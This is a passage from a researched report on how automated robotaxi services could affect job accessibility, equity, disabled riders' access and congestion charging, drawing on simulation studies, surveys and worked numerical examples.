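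All of these gains are probably too large. Ahmed and colleagues treat the robotaxi as an independent new option, although it closely resembles driving alone, and they acknowledge this weakness. In a logit model, adding a copy of the car option with the same cost and travel time raises the logsum by ln(1 + the share of people who drive), even though the copy gives travelers nothing new. Because 93.6% of high-income workers drive alone, this effect accounts for about $2.80 of their published $6.34. They also assume that robotaxis don't slow traffic, which rules out losses for any group in their estimates.

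The results by place depend less on these details. Workers at the thinly populated edge of the region gained the most, because they live far from jobs and have poor or no bus service. This pattern hardly changed when they had to wait ten minutes for a robotaxi and people in the densest districts only three. Using robotaxis only to reach public transport provided just 2–4% of the benefit.

*Robo-Taxis Are Likely to Increase Job Accessibility, Especially Among Low-Income Households* (Hyland and Ahmed, 2023), a later summary of the research, puts the benefit at around $500 a year for the average worker. That is about $2 per working day, much less than the earlier figures imply. Workers in households without a car gain the most, followed by those in low-income households. Black and Hispanic workers gain more on average than white and Asian workers.

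The finding about cars makes sense whatever the exact model, because people with fewer options benefit more from an improvement in one of them. When AMoD fares halve, Clara, the commuter from the earlier example, gains 4.6 minutes per trip. Her neighbour Emma, who makes the same trip and has the same tastes but has only the bus and AMoD because she doesn't own a car, gains 8.2 minutes. However, some households have no car because they live near good transit and many jobs, and they need a robotaxi less than people who can't afford to drive.

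### Why neighbourhood averages mislead

In Los Angeles, low-income neighbourhoods gained less than high-income ones in the 2020 study, although low-income workers gained more by its published figures. The reason is that many low-income neighbourhoods are dense, and robotaxis add less in dense places. An invented example with 100 workers in each of two neighbourhoods shows how this can happen:

| | Low-income workers | High-income workers | Neighbourhood average |
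|---|---|---|---|
| Inner district | 80 workers, gaining $7 each | 20 workers, gaining $5 each | $6.60 |
| Suburb | 20 workers, gaining $9 each | 80 workers, gaining $7 each | $7.40 |
| Average for the income group | $7.40 | $6.60 | |

Poorer workers gain more, both within each neighbourhood and overall, even though the poorer neighbourhood gains less. Drawing conclusions about individuals from averages for the places where they live is called the ecological fallacy. Hyland and Ahmed (2023), in *Equity Implications of Robo-Taxis on Job Accessibility*, found that neighbourhood averages in Southern California showed the opposite of the pattern among individuals for both age and income.

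They attribute the larger benefit for low-income workers to the same sensitivity to commuting options that determined the ranking in 2020. If they also used the same dollar conversion, the result for individuals may be wrong too. The warning still applies because averages for places can differ from averages for people, whichever group gains more.

Planners could waste money by subsidizing every ride from a low-income district, because the subsidy would also go to the district's richer residents and would miss poor people in the suburbs, who gain most from a ride in this example. A discount based on each rider's income would reach them.

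### Seattle, Washington and Switzerland

The same caution applies to simulations for other regions, because they mostly compare places. Nahmias-Biran and colleagues report that a study of the Seattle region by Childress and others found that low-income communities gained nearly as much accessibility as richer ones. Three of the study's four scenarios involved private cars and assumed that automation lets main roads carry 30% more traffic. That much extra capacity would make the congestion that hurt the centre of the dense prototype city much milder.

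Nahmias-Biran and colleagues review a study of Switzerland in which Meyer and others also allowed for higher road capacity. Well-connected towns and villages outside the suburbs gained the most access. Larger cities gained less or lost access, because traffic to and from them grew faster than the capacity of their roads. The split between centre and outskirts is the same as in the dense car city, though the models were very different.

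Two 2019 publications on Washington, DC, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Where Are Self-Driving Cars Taking Us?* and Cohn, Ezike and colleagues' *Examining the Equity Impacts of Autonomous Vehicles*, used a regional travel model to compare disadvantaged communities with others. In some scenarios, driverless cars mostly carried one person each, and in others they were fuller. The transit agency's options included leaving service as it was, cutting weak routes and automating its own vehicles. Fuller cars and better transit narrowed the existing gaps between communities.

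Fehr & Peers, the consultancy that worked on the Washington study, writes in *Autonomous Vehicles & Transportation Equity* that disadvantaged communities in Washington would probably gain access to jobs because they are centrally located, and that existing disparities in travel time would shrink. But these communities are already exposed to more than their share of pollution, and driverless cars would make that worse.

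Washington is also one of the cities that the dense car prototype represents, and in that model access fell in the centre. The two results may differ because the studies measure access differently. Someone in the centre lives near many jobs, so the number of jobs within reach can stay high despite traffic, while activity-based accessibility falls as soon as trips become slower.

### Would people move?

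*Simulating impacts of Automated Mobility-on-Demand on accessibility and residential relocation* (Zhou, Le and colleagues, 2021) used a simulation of Singapore to test whether households would move further out, where housing is cheaper, if cheap robotaxis made long trips easier. In the simulation, AMoD did not cause people to move outwards or increase the distance between homes and workplaces. Singapore is small and dense and has trains to most places, so the result is weak evidence about cities where people can move 50 kilometres further out.

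Adding AMoD to existing services raised overall accessibility. When the simulation also prohibited private cars, taxis and ride-hailing, overall accessibility did not rise, but inequality decreased because disadvantaged groups benefited more. In *Simulating Multi-scaled Impacts of Automated Mobility-on-Demand Services*, Le, Zegras and colleagues (2019) had also preferred adding AMoD to other modes.

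Clara and Emma show why a ban on cars can have both effects. After the fare cut, Clara would be 4.6 minutes per trip better off if she could keep her car. If the city bans cars, she has only the bus and AMoD, and would be 5.5 minutes worse off than before AMoD fares fell. Emma had no car to lose, so she still gains 8.2 minutes. The two women then have equal access, partly because Clara's has worsened.

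A ban also reduces traffic, so Clara would gain as well if the bus and the AMoD ride each became more than 5.5 minutes faster. But without more buses and trains, crowding would offset some of the benefit. Nguyen-Phuoc and colleagues recommend revising public transport timetables to cope with the extra demand after such a ban.

Better access can also raise rents. A tenant whose district becomes easier to reach may have to pay what she saves on travel in higher rent, or move away, while a homeowner next door keeps both the better transport and the higher property value. Basu and Ferreira (2020) simulate Singapore's housing market in *Can increased accessibility from emerging mobility services create a car-lite future?* and advise regulators to anticipate how housing and redevelopment will respond to new transport services. A model that assumes everyone stays at their present address leaves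 out this transfer from tenants to landlords.

### How a predicted gain can turn into a loss

Much of the predicted gain for people without cars comes from assuming low fares, short waits and an unchanged bus network. The table shows how the results for Emma and Frank change when these assumptions vary. Like Emma, Frank has no car and makes the same trip, but he has David's budget from the earlier example, so each dollar matters twice as much to him. The changes are relative to a city where AMoD costs as much as a taxi.

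| What changes | Emma (minutes per trip) | Frank (minutes per trip) |
|---|---|---|
| AMoD costs half the taxi fare | +8.2 | +5.6 |
| AMoD costs three-quarters of the taxi fare | +3.2 | +1.4 |
| Half fare, but the wait for AMoD is 10 minutes longer | +4.2 | +3.4 |
| Half fare, but the bus trip takes 10 minutes longer | +3.5 | −1.2 |
| Half fare, with both delays | −1.8 | −4.4 |
| Half fare, but the bus no longer runs | −7.0 | −20.9 |

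Frank loses more when the bus gets worse because he would still take it for 73% of his trips after the fare cut, compared with 53% for Emma. The people who most need a cheap service can therefore lose the most from a robotaxi fleet, even if they always have access to it.

The fare assumptions are very uncertain. The California study's fare of $0.30 a mile is just over a quarter of the per-mile charge in the sprawling prototype city when fares there are set at half the taxi fare. George Washington University's *Rethinking the Road* describes research showing that labour will remain a significant cost for robotaxi operators, since they still need people to run the service and the remaining jobs pay more. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Shared Roadways Platforms and Benefits Integrating Autonomous Travel Choices* (2026) argues that, unless costs change significantly, robotaxis are unlikely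 to fully replace private cars or ride-hailing for some time. If fares stay near those of ride-hailing, people who already pay for such rides may get a somewhat better service, but Frank gains almost nothing.

Short waits are expensive to provide where few people live. Suppose an operator keeps two idle cars per square kilometre and each car costs $80 a day, as in the earlier example. In a district with 400 rides a day per square kilometre, the idle cars add $0.40 to the cost of each ride. On the outskirts, with 40 rides, they add $4. The operator can charge more there, let people wait longer or stop serving the area, any of which would reduce the gain that models predict for the outskirts.

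Kuehnel, Frawley and Lu (2025), in *Transportation Equity in On-Demand Mobility*, simulated a fleet of eight-seat pooled vehicles in Berlin. Two of the three work for MOIA, a company that runs such services. They compared a maximum wait of 15 minutes everywhere with a rule that allowed waits of up to 25 minutes, and longer detours, for trips that started or ended outside the inner city.

With 550 vehicles, the looser rule raised the share of accepted requests from 87% to 91%, mainly by serving more people on the outskirts. But the 5% of passengers with the longest waits waited at least 20 minutes, up from 14, and the share of passengers whose journey would have been faster by public transport rose from 7.4% to 15.4%. An operator could also use the looser rule to save money by running fewer vehicles. With 450 vehicles, it accepted 89% of requests, while the uniform rule needed 650 vehicles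 to accept 88%.

For someone with no usable bus, waiting 20 minutes for a ride is much better than being refused one. But the accessibility studies would overstate the gain on the outskirts if they assumed the same short wait everywhere. Kuehnel and colleagues kept the number of requests fixed, so they could not show how many people would stop using a slower service.

The loss of bus service is probably the most dangerous of the three for people on low incomes. In Oh and colleagues' simulation of Singapore, buses and trains kept running as before despite losing passengers. A real agency might cut service, which would drive away more passengers and further reduce its revenue. People who can afford AMoD would leave first. Most of the access results described here leave out such service cuts, so they overstate access for people who depend on the bus.

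### Where robotaxis run and who rides them

Robotaxi companies have so far opened mainly in cities that resemble the car-dependent prototypes. HealthDay's *Most Americans Say They Don't Trust Driverless Cars* (2026) lists Houston, San Antonio and Orlando among Waymo's cities. Nahmias-Biran and colleagues give Atlanta as an example of a dense car city and Tampa, where Waymo opened in September, as an example of a sprawling one. Their results for these two types are therefore more relevant to current services than those for the transit city.

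However, the simulated fleets serve whole metropolitan areas, whereas Waymo's service area in Los Angeles covers only about 3% of Los Angeles County. Much of the county is mountain and desert, but most of the thinly populated, outlying places where Ahmed and colleagues found the largest simulated gains still have no robotaxis. People inside the service area already have more buses, taxis and ride-hailing to choose from.

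Operators have commercial reasons to leave it that way, since dense districts provide more rides per car and shorter empty trips between them.

Market shares show how quickly the service is spreading but not whom it serves. Lorinc reports an estimate that Waymo has about 10% of the ride-hailing market in San Francisco and about 5% in Los Angeles County. YipitData puts Waymo's share of spending at 15% in both places, perhaps because the dates, areas or fares differ. A survey would count both a low-income worker who takes one robotaxi a month when the night bus fails to come and a lawyer who rides to work every day as customers, but the lawyer accounts for far more of the rides and spending.

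Robotaxi rides are not clearly cheaper than Uber, which suggests that today's customers are richer than the people in the models' most optimistic scenarios. Researchers could test this directly by matching riders' household incomes to their trips and asking how they would otherwise have travelled. Average incomes for pick-up districts would not be enough, because a rich visitor and a poor resident can leave from the same street.

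Measures of accessibility also leave out job losses. In the research described by George Washington University, a shift to robotaxis would eliminate 57–76% of frontline jobs in the industry. The simulations hold each resident's income fixed, so they count the cheaper trips available to a ride-hailing driver who loses his job to the fleet, but not his lost income.

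## Access for disabled and older people and those without a phone or bank account

A cheap robotaxi ride is useful only to someone who can book it, get into the car and find their way from the kerb to the door. Taxi drivers often help with these steps. Automation saves the cost of drivers' wages but also removes this help, which affects passengers differently depending on their needs.

Many blind people can ride in an ordinary car, so a robotaxi could take them on trips for which they now depend on friends, relatives or drivers. Someone who uses a heavy powered wheelchair needs a vehicle with a ramp and usually another person to secure the chair.

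Heydarian, Whistler and Silverman (2026) surveyed 1,735 American adults in 2025 for *Navigating Toward AI*, an American Foundation for the Blind report. Of the blind and low-vision respondents, 83% didn't drive, and 47% thought it extremely important that companies develop automated vehicles, compared with 12% of sighted people. Of the 159 respondents with physical disabilities, 43% didn't drive, and only 9 people had ever ridden in an automated vehicle. At the rate for people without disabilities, about 17 would have. The researchers think many people with physical disabilities can't get into the cars, but the numbers are small and the comparison doesn't account for where people live.

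### Booking and paying

People can phone for a taxi or wave one down, and often pay in cash, but robotaxi passengers normally book and pay through an app. *Implications of vehicle automation for accessibility and social inclusion* (Milakis and van Wee, 2020) notes that this requires a smartphone, a data connection, a bank account and a credit card. It cites figures from 2017 and 2018, when about 30% of the population in Western Europe and the United States had no smartphone and 37% of adults in developing economies had no bank account. Both shares have probably fallen since. The people without accounts were mostly women, poorer people and people with less education, many of whom could benefit from a cheap ride.

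People who own a phone can still face barriers to access. Milakis and van Wee describe a survey in Edmonton, Canada, in which older people were anxious about fraud in online payments and uncomfortable with taxi apps. Some had only a basic phone because it was cheaper.

According to Waymo's *Wheelchair-accessible vehicles*, the company offers some help by phone to people who need a wheelchair-accessible ride, but not always to those without the app. In Phoenix, its staff will order the ride, but the instructions for calling them begin with opening the app. In Las Vegas, anyone can call the three taxi firms whose numbers Waymo lists, but their taxis have human drivers.

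Passengers need a phone and a bank account because of how companies sell rides, so an operator could remove these requirements without changing the car. Milakis and van Wee note that passengers would need neither on automated buses if they could wait at a stop and pay in cash.

Some people who can use the app can't afford the fare. In Heydarian and colleagues' survey, 22% of disabled people who had tried an automated vehicle said they couldn't afford another ride, compared with 14% of other riders. The disabled respondents were better educated and more often employed than disabled Americans in general, so the true share is probably higher.

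### Finding the car

When there is no driver to call out or get out and meet them, blind passengers have to work out which car is theirs. Of the 35 blind and low-vision people in a survey who had ridden in an automated vehicle, 49% called the experience fully accessible, compared with 75% of sighted riders. The blind and low-vision riders complained most often about difficulty finding the car, a lack of audible cues and unsafe places to get in or out.

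Waymo's app now lets riders honk the horn of a car waiting at the pick-up point. Waymo's *Accessibility features* also describes screen-reader support, a choice of how much the car narrates, and on-screen text of announcements for deaf riders. The survey can't show how well these features work, because it ended in October 2025 and 41% of the riders had used a self-driving Tesla.

Someone who has difficulty walking may be unable to reach a car that stops across a busy road. Waymo riders can ask for a pick-up on their own side of the street, although the company warns that they may still have to walk for a few minutes.

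### Drivers who refuse passengers

Human drivers don't always help disabled passengers, and some refuse to carry them. The US Justice Department sued Uber in September 2025, alleging that it routinely refuses blind people with service animals and people with folding or stowable wheelchairs. Uber asked the court to dismiss the case and disputes that it is a transportation company covered by the Americans with Disabilities Act, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Uber Technologies, Inc.*

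The department sued Lyft on similar grounds in November 2026, as ABC News' *DOJ sues Lyft for allegedly discriminating against people with disabilities* (2026) reports. The complaint puts the number of disabled people refused service at "hundreds, likely thousands". One of them, James Rath, says a driver at an airport refused to take his guide dog and drove off without cancelling the ride. Lyft rejects the allegations and says drivers who break its rules can permanently lose access to the app.

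The greatest advantage of a robotaxi for people with guide dogs may be that no driver can turn the dog away. The American Foundation for the Blind's *July 2026 Written Testimony on DC Autonomous Vehicle Law* (2026) reports that refusals have led some guide dog users to think they won't get another dog when their current one retires, so blind people's organisations have supported Waymo. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) lists the National Federation of the Blind of California and San Francisco's LightHouse for the Blind among 29 supporters of the company's latest expansion in the state.

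### Getting a wheelchair aboard

Kelsey Brickl, a disability rights advocate in New York, uses a powered wheelchair that weighs 388 pounds (176 kilograms). Brickl told Girnus (2026), in *As Waymo expands fleet, some wheelchair users will be left at curb*, that such a chair doesn't fold or fit in a trunk and that the people who need one can't slide onto a car seat.

No robotaxi company offers a driverless ride to passengers who need a wheelchair-accessible vehicle. The National Council on Disability (2025), a US federal agency, found that none of the companies it interviewed planned to design or build a wheelchair-accessible automated vehicle. Tesla has since said it is developing one but has given no date.

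Waymo spokesman Matthew Walsh told the Council of the District of Columbia in July 2026 that the company doesn't make vehicles and has found no electric model that is both fully wheelchair-accessible and suited to its equipment. Jonathan Rogers, who heads the city's Department of For-Hire Vehicles, responded that taxi companies don't make cars either, yet the city requires 20% of their fleets to be accessible (NOTUS, *D.C.'s Disabled Residents Have Dismal Transit Options. Would Waymo Help?*).

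Fitting a ramp to an electric car is a real engineering problem because the batteries in the floor get in the way, as Fitzgerald (2026) explains in *Waymo's Nevada Rollout Violates Accessibility Law, Disability Activist Claims*. A taxi company can instead use a petrol van and have the driver operate the ramp. But Waymo's engineering argument is weaker now that it has the Ojai, a van-style robotaxi built by the Chinese carmaker Zeekr. According to EV Magazine's *Meet the Ojai*, the vehicle was designed around riders from the beginning. Its flat floor and low step should help people who walk with difficulty, but Waymo still sends people who can't ride in its driverless cars to vehicles with human drivers. The vehicle Amazon designed for Zoox can't take wheelchairs either.

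A ramp would solve only part of the problem. One wheelchair user in Heydarian and colleagues' survey had tried a prototype with a ramp and said it was safe only if the car stopped beside a kerb. For example, a 1.2-metre ramp to a car floor 30 centimetres above the road would rise one metre for every four metres of length if it started from the road, but only one for every eight if it started from a 15-centimetre kerb. The car therefore has to find a free stretch of kerb.

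Once a wheelchair user is aboard, the chair has to be fastened to the floor and the passenger belted in. Drivers of accessible vehicles do this. Without a driver, the passenger needs equipment that does both automatically, which current robotaxis generally lack.

### What wheelchair users are offered instead

In San Francisco and Los Angeles, wheelchair users can use Waymo's app to order an accessible vehicle with a human driver. The driver helps them in and out and secures the chair, but won't stay with them for long outside the vehicle, for example to check them in at a hospital.

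The public can't easily tell whether wheelchair-accessible rides arrive as quickly as standard robotaxis. Ride-hailing companies in California must report response times for accessible rides to the state, but robotaxi companies don't have to, according to *2.3 Accessible Emerging Private Passenger Services* by San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA. Brickl says that contracted accessible rides can cost more and take longer to arrive. An accessibility board of the City of San Diego (2026) wants at least 10% of Waymo's fleet there to be wheelchair-accessible, at all hours and with the same waiting times as other cars.

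Referring passengers who need an accessible vehicle to another company may not be enough, as a case in Las Vegas shows. In August 2026, Nevada's transport regulator allowed Waymo to run up to 1,000 robotaxis in the city. State law lets an operator without accessible vehicles direct passengers to another provider, "if available". Brickl asked the regulator to reconsider because Waymo had not shown how it would serve people in heavy powered wheelchairs. The regulator replied that only a court could hear the challenge. Waymo said it would comply with the state's rules and was looking at ways to go beyond them. By October, Waymo's website listed three taxi firms.

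Brickl had already struggled to find a ride from the airport to the Las Vegas Strip. One company wanted $373 each way, and another charged $254 but only took wheelchairs of up to 300 pounds. She and her husband ended up changing hotels and paying $1,000 for an arrival package that included transport. Waymo's list doesn't include weight limits or prices, and referring people to existing taxis doesn't add accessible vehicles to the city.

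Robotaxis could reduce the number of wheelchair-accessible taxis. Taxis in Washington provided more than 166,000 wheelchair-accessible rides in 2025, about 96% of the city's total. Suppose a taxi company has 100 cars, 20 of them accessible, and loses so many other customers to robotaxis that it cuts its fleet to 70. The rule that 20% of the fleet must be accessible then requires only 14 accessible cars, although just as many wheelchair users need rides. Rides might also become more expensive, because fewer customers would share the cost of running the company.

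In Heydarian and colleagues' survey, 99% of disabled respondents thought good public transport was at least somewhat important, while 50% said the same of developing automated vehicles. In *'Driverless cars don't see disabled people as people'* (Giles, 2026), London campaigners call driverless taxis a diversion from the greater need to make public transport accessible. But existing services are often poor. People must book Washington's paratransit, a shared door-to-door service for disabled people, at least a day ahead, and Claire Stanley of the American Council of the Blind told NOTUS that a 20-minute trip can take an hour. Stanley wants robotaxis in the city, while wheelchair users there want the law to require accessible ones first.

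Carol Tyson of the Disability Rights Education & Defense Fund points out in *A wheelchair user crossed the street* (2025) that a wheelchair user may also have low vision. A horn that helps that person find the car is of little use if their wheelchair doesn't fit inside.

### During the ride and at the destination

Robotaxis have no driver to see when something is wrong with a passenger, so staff have to find out remotely, and passengers who fall asleep have caused emergency calls. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a man in Los Angeles who woke to find firefighters opening the door. A taxi driver would probably have woken him. Remote staff could just as easily misread the silence of a deafblind passenger, who may be unable to hear the speaker or see the screen. The American Foundation for the Blind therefore wants robotaxis to have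 several ways to communicate in an emergency, including through the passenger's own phone, and exits that disabled people can operate.

At the end of a trip, a driver can tell a passenger which side is safe to get out on and where the entrance is. One respondent to Heydarian and colleagues' survey had been left "nowhere near my actual destination more times than I can count", and said that complaints changed nothing. Another could set the destination only by moving a pin on a map, which they could not always do. A blind passenger dropped a block away may not know which way to go, and someone who tires quickly may not be able to walk that far.

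Better software could fix many of these problems, but it can't carry a bag upstairs or support someone on an icy path. Some older people need that kind of help more than they need a driver. If an operator has to send an assistant, it loses much of the saving from automation. Milakis and van Wee cite a Zurich study in which the driver accounts for 88% of a taxi's operating costs. Accessible rides could therefore remain expensive while other fares fall, unless the operator or the city spreads the cost over all passengers.

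### Why simulations miss these barriers

The framework that Milakis and van Wee use divides accessibility into four parts: where activities are, how the transport system works, when people and places are available, and what individuals can do. The AMoD simulations described earlier represent the first three in detail but cover the fourth mainly through characteristics such as age, income and car ownership. They may give an 80-year-old different preferences from a 30-year-old, but they assume that both can book the same car and board it equally quickly.

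Emma, the commuter without a car in the earlier example, shows how much this matters. Suppose Grace makes the same trip but uses a powered wheelchair that fits on the bus and not in a robotaxi. A model that ignores the wheelchair would give Grace the same results as Emma:

| Change from AMoD at the full taxi fare | Emma, and Grace in the model (minutes per trip) | Grace in reality (minutes per trip) |
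|---|---|---|
| AMoD costs half the taxi fare | +8.2 | 0 |
| Half fare, but the bus trip takes 10 minutes longer | +3.5 | −10 |
| Half fare, but the bus no longer runs | −7.0 | Can't make the trip |

The mistake would be hard to see in the city-wide average. If ten of every hundred people like Emma couldn't use the fleet, halving the fare would still produce an average gain of 7.4 minutes instead of 8.2. The same calculation applies to people who can't use a robotaxi because they have no phone or way to pay.

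Modellers could correct part of this by recording whether each simulated resident has a smartphone, can pay online, and needs a ramp or an assistant. The program would then remove AMoD from some people's options and add walking, waiting or boarding time for others. Modellers would also need to count accessible vehicles separately, since Grace could not use a fleet of 5,000 robotaxis if none had ramps.

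Pooled rides would also need different rules. If securing a wheelchair takes five minutes and the other passengers can accept a delay of only three, SimMobility's fleet controller will never match the wheelchair user with them. Wheelchair users would then wait longer for a shared ride even if every car had a ramp.

Travel surveys make the correction harder because they don't record the trips people gave up. If Grace stays home because no vehicle can carry her, a model based on her past travel may underestimate how much she wants to go out. Researchers would have to ask disabled people, including those who can't get into today's robotaxis, which trips they would make with a suitable vehicle. Heydarian and colleagues asked only people who had ridden in an automated vehicle whether the experience was accessible, so their results leave out people who couldn't ride at all.

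## Policies tested in simulations: charges, limits and links to transit

A city that expects robotaxis to add traffic can charge them for using the roads, limit their operations, or link them to public transport. Researchers have simulated all three but have tested charges much more thoroughly than limits.

### The delay one car causes others

Each car on a busy road slightly slows the cars behind it. Its passengers lose time in traffic themselves, but they pay nothing for the delay they cause other people, which economists call an externality. Because people ignore this delay when they decide whether and when to travel, busy roads carry more cars than they would if everyone took it into account.

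Suppose V cars an hour use a road and each takes t minutes, with t rising as V rises. Together they spend V × t minutes on it. One more car an hour increases this total by:

t + V × dt/dV

The added car itself spends t minutes on the road. It also slows every other car by dt/dV minutes, and since there are V of them, they lose V × dt/dV minutes in total. The charge that makes a traveller pay for this delay is therefore:

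charge = value of a minute × V × dt/dV

Simoni, Kockelman and colleagues (2018), in *Congestion Pricing in a World of Self-driving vehicles*, start from this formula in their tests of road charges for Austin, Texas. Under the Bureau of Public Roads formula, the delay to others is 0.6 × t₀ × (V/C)⁴, where t₀ is the travel time on an empty road and C is the road's capacity. That is always four times the delay that the driver experiences. The table applies it to a 5-kilometre road that takes 10 minutes when empty, with time worth $18 an hour, the value that Simoni and colleagues use for car users:

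| Traffic as a share of capacity | Driver's own delay | Delay to others from one more car | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 seconds | 23 seconds | $0.11 |
| 100% | 1.5 minutes | 6 minutes | $1.80 |
| 120% | 3.1 minutes | 12.4 minutes | $3.73 |

The right charge depends on how much traffic remains after people have responded to it. If a charge reduces traffic from 120% to 110% of capacity, it should be $2.64, the charge for the lower level, rather than $3.73, the charge for the original level. Modellers therefore have to adjust the charge and rerun the simulation until the charge and the traffic stop changing, which took Simoni and colleagues 10 to 15 runs.

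An empty robotaxi delays others as much as a full one, so the charge should be the same for both. The delay does more harm if the vehicle behind is a bus with 40 people aboard, but the simple formula gives every vehicle equal weight.

Large fleets complicate the calculation because some of the cars they delay are their own. If an operator owns 30% of the cars on a road, 30% of the delay caused by each of its cars falls on its own fleet and passengers. If slow rides cost the operator money, it already has some reason to avoid that share of the delay, so the charge at full capacity could fall from $1.80 to $1.26.

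### What each kind of charge changes

Few cities could calculate the exact charge for every road and minute, so most proposals are simpler. To compare them, take three robotaxi rides on roads like the one in the example. Two take place at rush hour with traffic at capacity, and one late in the evening at half capacity. Together they cause delays worth $5.04, and each charge in the table would raise that amount from the three rides:

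| Ride | Cost of delay | Flat trip fee | Distance charge | Charge on empty distance | Peak distance charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush hour, 4 km with a passenger, 4 km empty | $2.88 | $1.68 | $1.39 | $2.24 | $3.10 |
| Rush hour, 4 km with a passenger, 1 km empty | $1.80 | $1.68 | $0.87 | $0.56 | $1.94 |
| Late evening, 12 km with a passenger, 4 km empty | $0.36 | $1.68 | $2.78 | $2.24 | $0.00 |

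A flat trip fee discourages short, cheap rides most and may persuade some people to walk, but it does not charge operators for driving between passengers. *Spatial Pricing in Ride-Sourcing Markets under a Congestion Charge* (2020) models such a fee for ride-hailing in San Francisco. In the model, the total number of cars across 11 postcode areas fell by about 16%, but the number of idle cars fell by only 12%, so idle cars made up a slightly larger share of the fleet. The fee reduced car numbers more downtown, where one postcode area lost 22% of its cars, than in the western Sunset district, which lost 9%.

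A distance charge rewards shorter trips and less empty driving, but in the example it costs the evening passenger most, even though that ride delays hardly anyone. A charge on empty distance gives the operator a reason to improve its dispatching and to park idle cars. The operator could also avoid it by turning down customers who are far from the nearest car, many of whom are on the outskirts. The peak charge most closely matches the delay a trip causes. It also encourages people to travel at other times and the operator to reposition its cars before the rush.

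Cities can also charge for time on the road. *Impact of Congestion Charge and Minimum Wage on TNCs* (Li, Poolla and Varaiya, 2020) compares a fee per trip with a fee per vehicle-hour, which is charged whether or not a passenger is aboard. In its model of ride-hailing in San Francisco, the hourly fee left passengers and the company better off and raised more revenue for the city, because it penalised idle time. A $2 trip fee raised passengers' travel costs by 0.6% and cut the company's profit by 59.5%.

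Neither fee took many cars off the road, which Li, Poolla and Varaiya attribute to the minimum wage for drivers in their model. A robotaxi operator has no drivers to pay, so it may respond differently to the fees. More elaborate charges may not achieve much either. Vignon and Yin, cited by Li, Poolla and Varaiya, found little advantage in charging idle, solo and pooled vehicles different amounts.

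A charge can affect how a fleet drives as well as how many people use it. Kaddoura, Bischoff and Nagel (2020), in *Towards welfare optimal operation of innovative mobility concepts*, add congestion charges to the costs a robotaxi operator considers when routing and dispatching cars. The operator then has a reason to send an empty car to its next passenger by a quieter road, whereas the simulated cars in Prague always took the shortest path.

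In the earlier example, an extra ride costs $2.70 to provide, but the fare has to be $4.70 to cover the cost of the car as well. *A bottleneck model with shared autonomous vehicles* (Satsukawa and Takayama, 2025) found that charging commuters only what an extra ride costs to provide lowers their costs but leaves the operator with a loss. The best policy in the model combines such fares with congestion tolls.

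If fares must instead cover the full average cost, widening a road can make commuting more expensive, probably because the extra road space draws some passengers back to their own cars and leaves fewer to share the fleet's fixed costs.

### Four charges in Austin

Simoni and colleagues used MATSim to simulate 45,000 travellers, a 5% sample of the Austin region's travellers. In the scenario with the most robotaxis, there was one for every ten travellers, only 60% of them had access to a private car, and a 5-mile ride cost about $1.80 to $2.60.

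Without any charge, vehicle-miles were 22% higher and delay was 87% higher than in the scenario without automated cars, even though in the model a driverless car needs only two-thirds as much road capacity as an ordinary one. The published delay totals can't be right as labelled, because the total for the scenario without automated cars, 251,475 vehicle-hours a day, would be more than five hours for each traveller. An error in the units would not affect the 87% increase.

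They then tested four charges on all cars, whether private or shared. The results here are for the scenario with the most robotaxis, and the amounts are per person per day:

| Charge | Robotaxi share of trips | Public transport share of trips | Travellers' loss before any refund | Net gain if all revenue is returned | Share of revenue needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 per stretch of the busiest roads at rush hour | −22% | +82% | $1.07 | $0.07 | 94% |
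| $0.10 a mile from 7 a.m. to 8 p.m. | −20% | +83% | $1.39 | $0.18 | 89% |
| Separate charge for each road, updated every 15 minutes according to delay | −30% | +112% | $1.15 | $0.43 | 73% |
| Charge for time on the road, updated every 30 minutes according to congestion in the whole network | −11% | +42% | $0.88 | $0.63 | 58% |

All four charges reduced delay but left travellers worse off on average unless some of the revenue was returned to them. The last column, calculated from the two before it, shows the share that would have to be returned to offset their loss. With the fixed charge on busy roads, spending more than 6% of the revenue on running the scheme would cancel the benefit. The charge for time on the road could cover much higher running costs and still leave travellers better off. It also produced the largest gain and changed people's choices least.

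In another scenario, most people with access to a car had a private self-driving one. The mileage charge reduced trips in those cars by only 1.3% and left people worse off even with all the revenue returned. A charge that works for a shared fleet may therefore fail if people buy their own automated cars.

The gains are small, at most $0.63 per person per day, although they exclude benefits such as cleaner air. In the model, destinations are fixed and people can't skip an outing to avoid the charge. It also leaves out differences in income, so it can't show whether poorer travellers would be worse off.

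### Do charges burden poorer travellers?

The same charge reduces a poorer traveller's well-being more. For Clara, the commuter in the earlier examples, a $1.80 charge is as bad as 7.2 extra minutes of travel. For David, who earns less, it is as bad as 14.4 extra minutes. If both drive to work and the charge makes the trip 10 minutes faster, Clara is better off overall, while David is worse off. Emma and Frank, who have no car, don't pay the charge if they take the bus, and they benefit if the bus gets faster.

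Harper and Yang, in *Equity and Transportation System Implications of Shared Autonomous Vehicle Deployment*, provide some evidence on fares. They used MATSim to add pooled four-seat robotaxis to a simulation of Seattle and set the fare at $0.50 or $1 a mile. Passengers would face the same increase if a city charged $0.50 a mile and the operator passed all of it on. The study compares three vulnerable groups with employed car owners whose households earn $100,000 to $150,000 a year. Benefit here means the reduction in the combined burden of time and cost for trips that switched to robotaxis:

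| Group | Share of population | Share of the four groups' requests, at $0.50 and $1 a mile | Benefit, at $0.50 and $1 a mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income workers aged 18–64 | 11.1% | 9.2%, then 6.8% | 20.9%, then 9.9% |
| Low-income older people | 4.9% | 5.7%, then 3.3% | 22.4%, then 11.4% |
| Unemployed people aged 18–64 | 11.2% | 13.6%, then 15.3% | 21.2%, then 8.2% |
| Better-off workers with a car | 14.5% | 71.5%, then 74.6% | 29.6%, then 20.7% |

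Per person, better-off workers requested about six times as many rides as low-income workers at the lower fare and more than eight times as many at the higher one. Doubling the fare cut the benefit by about 30% for better-off workers and by more than half for low-income workers. The higher fare didn't deter all vulnerable groups equally, since the unemployed made up a larger share of requests at that fare, although the unemployed are not defined by income. The model assumes that richer people value their time more highly, which explains part of the overall pattern.

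Robotaxis made up about 3% of vehicles in this simulation, and the average road became only 1.3% slower. But a few roads became much slower, and morning traffic increased most in and around downtown. A rush-hour charge limited to that area would address much of the problem without raising the fare for a low-income passenger crossing the suburbs at noon.

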